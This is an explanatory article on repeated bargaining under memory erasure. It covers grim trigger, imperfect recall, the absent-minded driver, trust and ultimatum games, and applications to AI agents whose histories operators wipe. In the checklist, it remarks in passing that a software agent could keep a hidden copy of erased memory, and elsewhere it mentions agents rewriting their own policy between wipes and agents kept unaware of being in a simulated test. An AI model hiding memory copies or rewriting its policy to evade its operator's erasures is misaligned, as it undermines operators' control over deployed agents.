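# Repeated and one-shot bargaining when agents' memories of past dealings are erased

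## Bargaining once and bargaining repeatedly

Repeated bargaining is bargaining between parties who expect to deal with each other again. Firms and labour unions periodically renegotiate wages and working conditions, and government officials bargain with one another over a series of policies. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has long distinguished such relationships from single encounters. When two parties will meet again, each can punish the other later for breaking a promise, so agreements that would fail in a single encounter can hold.

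Repeated dealing helps bargains hold only if someone later knows what happened in earlier deals, and parties can lose that knowledge. Staff leave, archives burn, and an operator can clear an AI agent's stored history between deals. Understanding how such a loss affects a bargain first requires the standard account of why bargains hold when everyone remembers everything.

### One long negotiation, or many separate ones

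A single negotiation can run through many rounds. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) has two players divide one pie. One player proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. They take turns until one of them accepts. The result depends on how much each player loses from delay. If each round reduces each player's payoff by a fixed amount, and the player who opens loses less per round than the other, the opener gets the whole pie.

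In repeated bargaining, a new pie arrives after the old one is gone. *Repeated bargaining* (Rachmilevitch, 2017) combines one-shot and repeated bargaining in a model where players face a stream of pies of random size and enter an alternating-offers dispute whenever they fail to agree on one. A party that forgets during a negotiation loses track of the offers on the table, while one that forgets between negotiations loses track of how the other side behaved last time. Erasure here means the second kind of forgetting, in which the party no longer has access to the history of earlier encounters but still knows the rules and cares about future payoffs.

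The distinction between one-shot and repeated bargaining is not perfectly sharp, because a single negotiation can in effect contain a repeated game. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) had the players play a separate game in each period without agreement, which determined their payoffs for that period. They found that a single negotiation could then have many equilibria.

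### The trade game

The running example comes from *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990), a study of how medieval merchants enforced contracts without a state. Merchants at the Champagne fairs brought samples, and when they lacked the stock to meet demand, they exchanged promises to deliver or pay later. Either side could break its promise. The stage game is the single encounter that the parties play once or repeatedly. In it, each trader chooses to be honest or to cheat without first seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff of the trader who picks the row.

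| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 1 | −β |
| **Cheat** | α | 0 |

Here α is greater than 1, so cheating an honest partner gives a higher payoff than dealing honestly, and β is positive, so the victim ends up worse off than if no trade had happened. Milgrom and his co-authors also require α − β < 2. Mutual honesty then has the largest total payoff, because compared with honest trade, the victim loses more (1 + β) than the cheat gains (α − 1).

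Suppose the traders meet once. A trader who cheats gets α instead of 1 if the partner is honest, and 0 instead of −β if the partner cheats. Cheating is better either way, so both cheat and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had been honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual cheating is its only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither trader gains by departing alone. Talking beforehand does not help, because a trader who has promised honesty and believes the partner's promise still gets α by cheating and only 1 by being honest.

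### The ultimatum game

The trade game is about keeping a deal. The simplest model of who gets how much is the one-shot ultimatum game, which *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) presents with K indivisible units of a good. A proposer names a division, which a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Each cares only about how many units it gets.

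Almost any split can be an equilibrium if the responder can make threats that it would not want to carry out. Suppose K = 100 and the responder plans to reject everything except an even split. The proposer can then do no better than offer 50, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. But if the proposer offered 30 anyway, the responder would give up 30 units by rejecting it and get nothing in return.

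Subgame perfect equilibrium is a stricter standard that excludes such threats. It requires every planned move to be the best one available when it is made, even in situations that never arise if both players follow their plans. Only two equilibria meet this standard. In one, the responder accepts every offer and gets 0. In the other, the responder rejects only an offer of 0 and gets 1. A responder facing a single ultimatum over 100 units therefore gets at most 1 unit. But if the same two players will meet again, refusing 30 now might bring a better offer later, provided the proposer remembers the refusal.

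### How much the future weighs

To compare a gain today with losses later, game theorists use a discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of one unit of payoff in the next round. A payoff two rounds away counts for δ², and so on. Someone who gets 1 in every round, starting now, therefore holds a stream worth

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Ozdaglar (2010), in *Lecture 15* of an MIT game theory course, sets δ = 1/(1 + r), where r is the interest rate. In experiments, δ usually means the probability that there will be another round. The expected number of rounds, counting the present one, is then 1/(1 − δ), so with δ = 0.9 the parties expect ten rounds.

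For repetition to sustain cooperation, the horizon has to be open, with no known final meeting. If both traders know they will meet exactly twenty times, they will both cheat in round twenty whatever has happened before, because they have no future dealings to protect. Conduct in round nineteen then cannot affect round twenty, so both cheat in nineteen too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Ozdaglar proves more generally that if the stage game has a single equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomising), a known finite number of repetitions produces that equilibrium in every round. This holds even if both traders have flawless memories, but it depends on each being certain of the other's motives. A small chance that the other is irrational in the right way can sustain cooperation in a long finite game, so reputation can matter there.

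### Cheating forever after one betrayal

Now suppose the trade game continues without a known end, and both traders adopt the harshest simple rule, which game theorists call grim trigger. Each trader is honest until somebody cheats, then cheats in every later round.

Consider a trader whose partner follows this rule, with no cheating so far. Staying honest is worth 1/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth α now and 0 in every round after that, because the partner will never be honest again and the best reply to a permanent cheat is to cheat. Honesty is at least as good when

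1/(1 − δ) ≥ α, which rearranges to δ ≥ (α − 1)/α.

The threshold for δ is 1/2 when α = 2. It rises to 3/4 for a stronger temptation of α = 4 and falls to 0.2 for a mild one of α = 1.25. If δ is read as the probability that the traders meet again, the condition is that the expected number of meetings must be at least α.

Unlike the threat in the ultimatum game, this punishment is credible and so passes the stricter test. After a betrayal, each trader expects the other to cheat forever. Returning to honesty would lower a trader's payoff by β in the current round and change nothing later, so both prefer to keep cheating. No other punishment can lower the threshold, because a trader can always secure 0 by cheating and grim trigger already holds the offender to 0. The traders therefore cannot sustain honesty in every round below (α − 1)/α.

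The condition does not depend on the size of β. But β does affect how much a victim suffers, and it matters for milder rules such as tit-for-tat, under which a trader starts honest and then copies the partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat requires knowing only the partner's last move, while grim trigger requires one fact about the whole history, whether anyone has ever cheated.

People respond to δ roughly as the theory suggests, though only with practice. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools experiments from 15 papers with 2,415 participants, who played many series of rounds with random endings. It estimates how often people would cooperate in the opening round of a game equivalent to the trade game with α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, where the threshold is 1/3. In the first series, raising δ, here the chance of another round, from 0.105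 to 0.895 increased cooperation only from 49% to 62%. By the fifteenth series, the same change increased it from 20% to 81%. Even then, players cooperated only half the time when δ was 0.5, which is above the threshold. Honesty becomes possible at the threshold, but mutual cheating in every round remains an equilibrium at any δ.

### The folk theorem

The trade game is one case of a much more general result, called the "folk theorem" because game theorists believed it before anyone had written a proof. If players observe the past and are patient enough, any feasible pattern of average payoffs that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself can arise in equilibrium. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves that for two players this holds even when every punishment must be credible. An earlier version by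 the economist James Friedman uses only the threat of returning permanently to the one-shot equilibrium, which is enough for the trade game.

The theorem allows many different bargains, including unequal ones. Take α = 2 and β = 1, and suppose two traders agree to repeat a four-round cycle. Both are honest for three rounds, and in the fourth the first trader may cheat while the second stays honest. The first trader averages about 1.25 per round and the second about 0.5. Both do better than the 0 they could secure alone, so if they are patient, the threat that sustains an even deal can also sustain this lopsided one. Repetition widens the set of bargains that can hold but doesn't select one, so the traders can still bargain over which to adopt.

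All of this assumes that players can see what happened. Ozdaglar states this assumption at the outset and calls it perfect monitoring, meaning that every player observes the outcomes of all past periods. Fudenberg and Maskin first let players observe even the probabilities with which others randomise, then show that observing the actions alone is enough. Neither result covers a player who observed past play but no longer remembers it.

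### Losing the memory and losing the future

Grim trigger deters cheating because how the partner acts later depends on what the player does today. Ozdaglar notes that when the partner's strategy ignores today's action, the player can do no better than maximise the current payoff, which in the trade game means cheating. In the extreme case, where traders never meet the same partner twice and later partners can learn nothing about their conduct, Milgrom and colleagues prove that everyone cheats at every opportunity, however patient they are.

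A trader who is about to leave the market for good also cheats, but for a different reason. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, separate the two ingredients: somebody must monitor actions, so that future play can depend on them, and players must be patient, so that changes in future play matter to them. For games with noisy observation they derive a limit on how strong incentives can be:

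gain from deviating ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ].

Detectability measures how far a deviation shifts the signals it leaves, and the gain and the variance are averages over the course of play. Detectability and patience multiply, so enough patience can make up for detectability that is small but not zero. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 8* of another MIT course, expresses this trade-off as the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ. If detectability is zero, the right-hand side is zero for every δ below 1, and no amount of patience will produce an honest trade. Sugaya and Wolitzky also count signals that reach only a neutral mediator who advises the players. So erasing both traders' memories need not reduce detectability to zero if a third party has kept a record and can still act on it.

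A stake in the future can shape a bargain even when nobody draws on past dealings. In Rachmilevitch's model, a dispute over one pie destroys each new pie that arrives while it lasts. The model has exactly one equilibrium in which players behave the same way whatever happened in earlier bargains. If pies average 10 units, the proposer takes the whole of any pie of 5 or less, because the responder would lose too much future business by refusing. With δ = 0.9, the responder gets about 7 units of a pie of 20. As δ falls towards 0, that share shrinks to nothing, as in the one-shot ultimatum game. The players need to remember only the current dispute, so erasing their previous dealings would not change the bargain.

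Erasing a trader's memory does not change α, β or δ. The trader still wants the next hundred honest trades and may still fear a partner who remembers. But the trader can no longer treat a partner who cheated differently from one who was honest, and the folk theorem requires that somebody can. Which part of the result fails depends on whose memory was erased and what the others know about the erasure.

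## State what is erased, from whom, and who knows it

To work out how an erasure affects a bargain, one first has to include it in the game, which game theorists normally do by specifying precisely what a player can no longer tell apart.

### Information sets and perfect recall

An information set is a group of situations that a player cannot distinguish when choosing. The player must plan the same action, or the same odds of each action, for all of them. Forgetting merges information sets, which leaves fewer possible plans.

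In a two-round trade game, the first round can end in four ways: both honest (HH), the trader honest and the partner cheating (HC), the reverse (CH), or both cheating (CC). A trader who remembers everything can plan a different second move for each outcome. Counting the opening move, the trader has 2 × 2⁴ = 32 possible plans without randomising. The table shows what remains when various memories are erased.

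| What the trader knows in round two | What the trader cannot tell apart | Possible plans |
|---|---|---|
| Both moves | Nothing | 32 |
| The partner's move only | HH from CH, HC from CC | 8 |
| Its own move only | HH from HC, CH from CC | 8 |
| Only that this is round two | All four outcomes | 4 |
| Not even the round | All four outcomes and the start of round one | 2 |

A trader who remembers only their partner's last move can still play tit-for-tat. A trader who knows only the round number cannot respond to cheating, and one who knows neither can only always be honest, always cheat, or randomise with the same odds each round.

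Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define the distinction using a player's experience, which is the sequence of information sets the player has passed through and the actions it took there. A player has perfect recall if any two situations in the same information set have the same experience, and imperfect recall otherwise.

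Under this definition, a trader who never learned the partner's move and one who learned it and then forgot have the same information set in round two. To represent forgetting, the model must include an earlier moment at which the trader held the information. Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, think the standard model conflates the information players receive under the rules with what they retain, so they describe the two separately. In their chess example, two amateurs at a board must memorise the earlier moves, while an online platform displays the full list. A player with no memory of the game is handicapped at the board but can look up the moves on the platform.

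### Four things a party can lose

Ritzberger, in *Recall in extensive form games*, splits perfect recall into three requirements: players remember what they did, they remember what they knew, and their information sets are ordered in time. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, point out that these requirements are independent, so an erasure can violate one without violating the others. For bargaining, it helps to distinguish a fourth loss, forgetting who the other party is.

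A party that forgets what it did cannot tell whether it kept its last promise. A party may also forget what it knew, which includes anything it observed, such as how its partner behaved. The partner's identity is formally part of this knowledge, but forgetting it has a separate effect. A trader may remember that one of ten partners cheated last month without knowing which one to punish.

Piccione and Rubinstein call a player absentminded if it cannot tell whether it has already been in its present situation. An AI agent that starts every negotiation from the same stored state is in this position, unless something shows it a date or a round number. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) notes that absentmindedness cannot occur if players always know how many actions have been played, so a counter is enough to prevent it. Without a counter,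 a bargainer may not recognise a final offer as final. Wittbrodt (2025) shows in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* that this can be a source of bargaining power.

A player can have imperfect recall even if no individual forgets anything. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation in which the "player" is an organisation whose agents share its interests but cannot communicate. A firm that replaces its negotiator and loses the files has imperfect recall in this sense.

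### The absent-minded driver

Absentmindedness raises a difficulty that mostly does not arise with the other losses, because what a player should believe at a given moment depends on its own plan. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a driver leaves a bar to go home by highway. The second exit leads home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and the driver will not remember having passed one.

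Without randomising, the driver can plan to exit, which gives 0, or to continue, which gives 1. Home is out of reach. Now suppose the driver continues with probability p at each exit. The trip ends at home with probability p(1 − p) and at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Then the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. Under the plan, every trip passes the first exit and two-thirds of trips get to the second, so the probability of being at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose the driver could choose a new probability q for this exit and any later one. That would be worth

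3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q),

which is highest at q = 1/3. The driver now wants to continue half as often as planned, despite having learned nothing that was not already certain in the bar. The only rule that survives this kind of review is to exit with probability 5/9. Judged from the bar, that rule is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the original plan.

Whether the driver should change the plan depends on what a driver at an exit controls. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. On their account, the driver decides only the present action and takes the behaviour at the other exit as given. If the driver exits with probability 1/3 at the other exit, then leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

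Piccione and Rubinstein had set out this solution themselves, but in their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they refuse to treat it as the only correct one. They ask why a driver should think that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. Itzhak Gilboa's reply replaces the driver with two independent agents, each equally likely to move first. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent again exits with probability 1/3. In another equilibrium, one agent exits and the other continues, which gives an expected payoff of 2, more than any absent-minded driver can achieve. Barton Lipman describes the opposite assumption, under which a new rule carries over to later exits, and gets an exit probability of 5/9.

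Changing beliefs are not a problem in themselves. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger with no control over a car that leaves the road at each of two exits with probability 1/2. The passenger gives the car a 1/4 chance of passing both exits when judging from the start, and a 1/3 chance when judging at an exit. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both therefore looks like a bad buy at the start and a good one at an exit. But the passenger can predict this change. Even judged from the start, buying a ticket at every exit gains $5 on average, because the passenger ends up with more tickets on the trips that go further.

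For most cases of erasure I would take the planning answer as the default, as Piccione and Rubinstein do when commitment is possible.

An operator who writes an agent's policy before deployment is like the driver at the bar, and the best policy is the one that looks best at that point. The dispute matters for an agent that can rewrite its own policy between memory wipes.

### What recall is worth

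Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, define the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. They split the player's information sets only as far as needed to restore the player's memory of what it once knew or did, so that new information is not counted as memory. A driver who could count exits would get 4 instead of 4/3, so the value of recall in that example is 3.

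Berker and colleagues find that when a player has no opponent and follows the best available plan, all the loss from forgetting comes from absentmindedness and chance events. If a game has neither, the value of recall is exactly 1. Forgetting its own moves then doesn't lower the player's payoff, because a player with a fixed plan can work out from the plan what it must have done.

Either source alone can make the value of recall grow without limit. In one example, Lenny must choose left n/2 times in a row and then right n/2 times to win 1, and his memory resets after every choice. He would win for certain with recall, but without it he can do no better than toss a coin each time, which gives him a 2⁻ⁿ chance of winning, or 1 in 1,024 for ten choices. In another example, Dory sees one of n options drawn at random and must name it twice, but she forgets it after the first time. Forgetting lowers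 her chance of winning from 1 to 1/n.

More recall cannot lower what a lone player gets from its best plan, because the player could ignore the extra memory. But it can make it possible to get stuck on a bad plan in new ways. Call a plan stable if no change at a single information set would help. Berker and colleagues give a game where a forgetful player has only one stable plan, worth 1, while a player with full recall also has a stable plan worth almost nothing. In the bad plan, the player avoids a branch because it expects to choose badly there, and since it never goes there, it gains nothing by correcting the bad choice.

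When there is a second player, recall can hurt even if everyone reasons well. Alice is deciding whether to entrust money to Bobble, an investment bot that starts with a free trial. The payoffs below use 0.1 for the paper's small parameter.

| What happens | Bobble gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bobble defects in the trial | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bobble cooperates in the trial, then defects | 3 | 0 |
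| Bobble cooperates both times | 2 | 1 |

If Bobble remembers whether the trial is over, it will cooperate in the trial and then take the money. Alice foresees this and walks away. If Bobble cannot tell the trial from the real stage and plans to cooperate, it is equally likely to be in either one. Defecting now would then give it 3 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 1.5, while cooperating gives 2, so Alice can trust it. Perfect recall cuts Bobble's payoff from 2 to 0 and Alice's from 1 to 0.1.

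### When there is no equilibrium to find

Every finite game with perfect recall has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Games with imperfect recall may have none, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) illustrate in *Imperfect-Recall Games* with a forgetful penalty shoot-out. The shooter picks left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten the first choice, and can score only if the two match. If the shooter favours one side, the goalkeeper will dive that way, so any equilibrium would need both to choose evenly. But a shooter who tosses a fresh coin each time picks two different sides half the time. Always picking the same side would raise the shooter's payoff from 0 to 1 if the goalkeeper still chose evenly, so the even split is not an equilibrium.

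Remembering one coin toss would fix this, since the shooter could follow its result both times. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) finds that either absentmindedness (losing count) or ordinary forgetfulness alone can leave a two-player game without an equilibrium, even with only two options per decision.

Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is also hard. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the approximate version of this problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Even with a single forgetful player, deciding whether some plan reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, whereas such problems can be solved in polynomial time if the player has perfect recall.

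One solution is to use a weaker equilibrium condition. In a CDT equilibrium, named after causal decision theory, no player gains by changing its action at one moment while all its other actions stay fixed. Aumann and his co-authors defend this view of the driver, and such an equilibrium always exists. The alternative, based on evidential decision theory, assumes that a change applies every time the same information set recurs, and an equilibrium of this kind may not exist. The weaker condition allows some poor outcomes. Suppose a player earns 2 for choosing right twice, 1 for choosing left twice and less for a mismatch, and forgets the first choice before making the second. Choosing left twice is a CDT equilibrium, because each choice is best given the other.

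CDT equilibria are at least practical to compute. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms on 61 problems, some modelled on AI agents that must not know whether they are in a simulated test. A leading commercial solver could find the best plan only in tiny cases. Regret-matching algorithms found CDT equilibria, typically many times faster than standard gradient methods.

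### Secret and announced erasure

Bobble's forgetfulness helps only because Alice knows about it. The table varies what Alice believes while keeping the payoffs the same. Berker and colleagues analyse the two cases in which her belief is correct, and the other two follow from the payoffs they use.

| Bobble's memory of the trial | What Alice believes | What Alice does | Bobble gets | Alice gets |
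|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Walks away | 0 | 0.1 |
| Erased | Erased | Trusts | 2 | 1 |
| Erased | Intact | Walks away | 0 | 0.1 |
| Intact | Erased | Trusts | 3 | 0 |

If the erasure is announced, Alice and Bobble both get the cooperative outcome. If it is secret, Alice leaves and the outcome is the same as with no erasure, although Bobble would have cooperated if she had stayed. If the announcement is false, Bobble gets its highest payoff by exploiting Alice, so she has good reason to ask for proof.

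Keeping the erasure secret can also protect cooperation. In the trade game, a partner who does not know that a trader has forgotten their past dealings still has reason to fear punishment.

### A checklist for any case

Six questions fix the game before any analysis of what the parties will do.

1. Who forgets? It may be one party, both, or everyone, including any third party that keeps a record.
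2. What do they forget? Writing out the information sets before and after the erasure, as in the two-round table, shows which replies are no longer possible.
3. When does it happen? Schlegel and Sun distinguish forgetting something already observed from committing to forget something one has yet to observe. A buyer who commits before inspecting a secret can reassure the seller in time to affect whether the seller reveals it.
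4. Do the others observe it? In Schlegel and Sun's model, a party forgets by taking a pill. The other players see this, and the party remembers having taken it. A secret erasure removes the other players' knowledge, and an erasure that the party never notices removes its own.
5. Does anyone expect it? A party that does can leave itself an instruction. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still send the order to fire. In the same way, a trader might lose the history of a dispute and keep a note not to deal with that partner. A partner who expects the erasure can wait and cheat just before it.
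6. Do copies survive? A software agent could keep a hidden one. Schlegel and Sun propose running agents in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that let outsiders verify which code is running, though researchers have shown that attackers can extract information from such hardware. A visible log can also undo an erasure, as the move list does in online chess.

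## Check whether two parties can still discipline each other

A party keeps a bargain today if breaking it would make the other side behave worse later. After writing out the information sets, the next step is to check whether this still holds for each party. Game theorists simplify the check when parties discount the future: a plan is credible if no party can ever gain by departing from it for one round and then returning to it.

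In the cases below, Ana and Ben meet repeatedly with no known final round, and both know who forgets what. A party that forgets can still see the date, so it can change its move in one round without changing it in every round.

### One trader forgets

Suppose Ben starts each round of the trade game with no access to earlier rounds, while Ana remembers everything. Ben's move can depend on the date or on a coin toss, but not on what Ana did before. If Ana cheats instead of being honest, she gains α − 1 when Ben is honest and β when he cheats. His later moves stay the same, so she cheats in every round.

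Ben can work out that Ana will cheat. If he is honest anyway, he loses β, and although Ana would remember his honesty, she has no reason to repay it. Both therefore cheat in every round, however patient they are. No equilibrium contains an honest trade, not even one that rests on threats nobody would carry out.

Erasing one trader's memory is therefore enough to end cooperation, and the trader who still remembers is the first to lose the reason to be honest. A log of Ben's own moves would not help, because it would not include Ana's.

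### The investor and the trustee

In a trust game, only one side can cheat. Ana decides whether to invest with Ben. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does, Ben sees the investment and chooses whether to honour it or cheat. If he honours it, each of them gets 1. If he cheats, he gets α and she gets −β.

Suppose Ana invests until Ben cheats and then never invests again. Ben weighs the same payoffs as a trader facing grim trigger, so he is honest if δ ≥ (α − 1)/α. He can weigh them without any memory, as long as he knows that Ana's later investments depend on what he does now. If Ana is the one who forgets, Ben loses nothing later by cheating. He would therefore cheat, so she doesn't invest.

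The investor's memory is not enough on its own, because the one-round check also applies to Ana, and she fails it. She plans to refuse after a cheat, but Ben doesn't know that he cheated, so he would honour a new investment just as he honoured the earlier ones. Investing again would bring Ana 1 instead of 0, so she would forgive him at once, and since Ben can foresee that, he cheats. The plan is an equilibrium, because neither gains by departing from it while the other follows it, but it rests on an empty threat like the responder's in the one-shot ultimatum game.

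Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, describe the same failure in a market where an established shop faces a series of possible entrants. Each entrant sees only what happened in the previous period. Suppose entrants stay out unless the shop has just let somebody in peacefully. A patient shop will then fight every entrant, whatever happened before. But an entrant who expects this should stay out even after a peaceful entry. Letting somebody in then does the shop no later harm, so its threat to fight is no longer credible.

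Randomising can restore some trust. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and δ = 0.9, and Ben honours each investment with probability 1/2. Ana expects 0 whether she invests or refuses, so she is willing to base her choice on what Ben did before. After a cheat, she invests again with probability 8/9 and otherwise ends the relationship for good. Honouring is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 to Ben, and cheating is worth 2 + 0.9 × (8/9 × 10) = 10, so he is willing to randomise.

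This kind of equilibrium is also fragile. Bhaskar and colleagues add to each player's payoffs a small random amount that only that player sees. Ana then almost always strictly prefers one choice, and her preference doesn't depend on Ben's past. Their theorem covers games in which players move one at a time and at most one has unlimited memory. The only equilibria that survive the random amounts are those in which players ignore any past conduct that doesn't affect present payoffs, so there is no investment in the trust game.

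An amnesiac trustee can therefore be honest, but only reliably if something makes the investor carry out her threat to refuse. Ana might commit to it in advance, as an operator can by writing a refusal rule into an agent that cannot revise it. A single mark that shows Ben he has cheated her would also be enough. If he saw the mark, he would expect no further investments and would cheat on any that came, so she would be right to refuse.

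### An even split of 10 units

Suppose Ana and Ben play an ultimatum game over 10 indivisible units in every round, with Ana always proposing. In a single meeting, Ben gets at most 1 unit. If both remember past rounds, they can sustain an even split by having Ana offer 5 and Ben reject anything less. If he ever accepts less, they switch permanently to the one-shot outcome, in which she offers 1 and he takes it. Rejecting an offer doesn't affect later rounds.

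Ben's hardest case is an offer of 4. Accepting it is worth 4 now and 1 in each later round, while rejecting it is worth nothing now and 5 in each later round. He rejects it if

5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ 1/2.

Ana has no reason to offer less than 5, since a lower offer would get her 0 for that round instead of 5. After the switch, both are playing an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so neither gains by deviating. If the switch were instead to the harsher one-shot outcome where Ben gets 0, δ ≥ 4/9 would be enough.

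If Ana forgets, her offers cannot depend on whether Ben gave in earlier, so he accepts any positive amount. If Ben forgets, he can still reject an offer of 4, but his decision can depend only on the date and the current offer. If he accepts 5 and rejects anything less, Ana's best offer in later rounds is 5 even if he took 4 earlier. Taking 4 therefore doesn't reduce his later offers, so he takes it, and the even split cannot be sustained.

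The argument rules out any share above 1 unit for Ben if neither player randomises and Ana keeps at least one unit in every round. The second condition excludes the case where Ben rejects anything less than all 10 units. Ana would then get nothing whatever she offered, so she could let her offers depend on the past.

As in the trust game, the players can still discipline each other by randomising, but only in a narrow case. Suppose Ben always accepts 5 or more and accepts a smaller offer x with probability 5/(10 − x), so he accepts 4 five times out of six. Ana then expects 5 from any offer up to 5, so she is willing to punish Ben for accepting a low offer. With δ = 0.9, if she cuts her next offer to 0 with probability 8/9 after he accepts 4, he is indifferent between accepting and rejecting 4. In theory, she offers 5 every time, but the small private payoffs that Bhaskar and colleagues add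 would break this plan too.

### Erasure at random times

So far, the forgetful party has lost all memory before each round, but many real erasures happen only occasionally, such as after a crash or a change of staff. Suppose that after each round of the trade game, both traders lose the history with probability q and restart honestly. If they keep the history, they follow grim trigger.

A trader who cheats gains α − 1 now. Each later round of punishment costs 1, because the trader gets 0 instead of 1, but the punishment lasts only until the next erasure. The chance that it is still running k rounds later is (1 − q)ᵏ. Honesty therefore holds if

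α − 1 ≤ δ(1 − q) + δ²(1 − q)² + δ³(1 − q)³ + …

The sum on the right is δ(1 − q)/(1 − δ(1 − q)), so the condition becomes

δ(1 − q) ≥ (α − 1)/α.

The punishment is credible for the same reason as under ordinary grim trigger. A risk of erasure affects the temptation to cheat just as a risk that the relationship will end would, even though the traders expect to keep meeting. With α = 2 and δ = 0.9, cooperation survives as long as q is below about 0.44, or one erasure every two and a quarter rounds on average. The table gives the highest q at which cooperation survives for other levels of temptation.

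| Temptation α | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.09 |

As traders become more patient (δ approaches 1), the limit on q rises toward 1/α. At α = 4, even extremely patient traders therefore cannot sustain honesty if they lose the history more than a quarter of the time. The same condition applies if only one trader forgets, provided that both notice and treat it as a fresh start.

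Erasing memories on a known schedule does far more damage than erasing them at random. If the operator wipes both traders' memories after every tenth round, nothing in round ten can affect round eleven. Each block of ten rounds becomes a game with a known final meeting, and both traders cheat throughout. If the wipe instead comes at random, with probability 0.1 after each round, it is equally frequent on average, but both traders stay honest when α = 2 and δ = 0.9.

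### When the last round survives

An erasure may also spare recent events. Tit-for-tat needs only the partner's last move, but it makes a poor threat. Take α = 2 and β = 0.5. A trader who cheats a tit-for-tat partner once and then accepts one round of retaliation gets α − δβ over two rounds instead of 1 + δ. This is unprofitable only if

δ ≥ (α − 1)/(1 + β) = 2/3,

compared with 1/2 under grim trigger. The victim's side is worse. If both follow tit-for-tat after a cheat, they take turns cheating each other, and the victim, who cheats next, also gets α − δβ over each two rounds. Forgiving would bring 1 + δ. Whenever δ is above 2/3, the victim would rather forgive, so retaliation is credible only when δ is exactly 2/3.

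The traders can solve this problem by remembering both moves of the last round. Each is honest in the first round, and after that only if both were honest in the round before. If either cheats, both cheat in every later round, because each round of cheating triggers the next. This is grim trigger with a one-round memory. The threshold is still (α − 1)/α, and the threat is still credible. Erasing everything except the last deal would therefore not weaken this bargain.

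Bhaskar and colleagues' argument does not apply here because the traders move at the same time. After any cheating, each trader strictly prefers to cheat because the other is about to do the same.

Under this rule, one mistake ends cooperation for good. Cooperation recovers under a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, in which each trader is honest if both made the same move last time and cheats otherwise. A single cheat then leads to one round of mutual cheating, after which both return to honesty. This lighter punishment deters cheating only if α ≤ 1 + δ, so it cannot sustain honesty at α = 2, however patient the traders are.

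Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, work out how forgiving a rule can be without inviting exploitation. They study rules that react to the partner's last n moves, when players care about their average payoff over an endless game. For the trade game with α = 2 and β = 1, a trader who remembers one move must answer honesty with honesty and may forgive a cheat at most half the time. A trader who remembers two moves may forgive a single cheat up to three-quarters of the time on average, but two in a row at most half the time. If the trader only counts cheats over the last n rounds, each cheat must lower the probability of honesty by at least 1/(2n), or five percentage points when n is 10.

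These rules remain equilibria even if the partner can remember more than n rounds. But they are equilibria in the weaker sense, which does not guarantee that a trader would want to carry out the punishment.

### Folk theorems for short memories

A bargain in which both traders are always honest is the easiest to remember, since every round looks the same. The unequal bargain described earlier, in which the first trader may cheat in every fourth round, is harder because traders without a clock must remember the previous three rounds to know when the fourth has come. Robert Aumann suggested in 1981 that limiting memory might therefore reduce the number of equilibria that the folk theorem allows.

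Sabourian (1998), in *Repeated Games with M-Period Bounded Memory (Pure Strategies)*, characterises the outcomes that credible plans can sustain in games without discounting, and finds that the set grows roughly exponentially as players remember more rounds.

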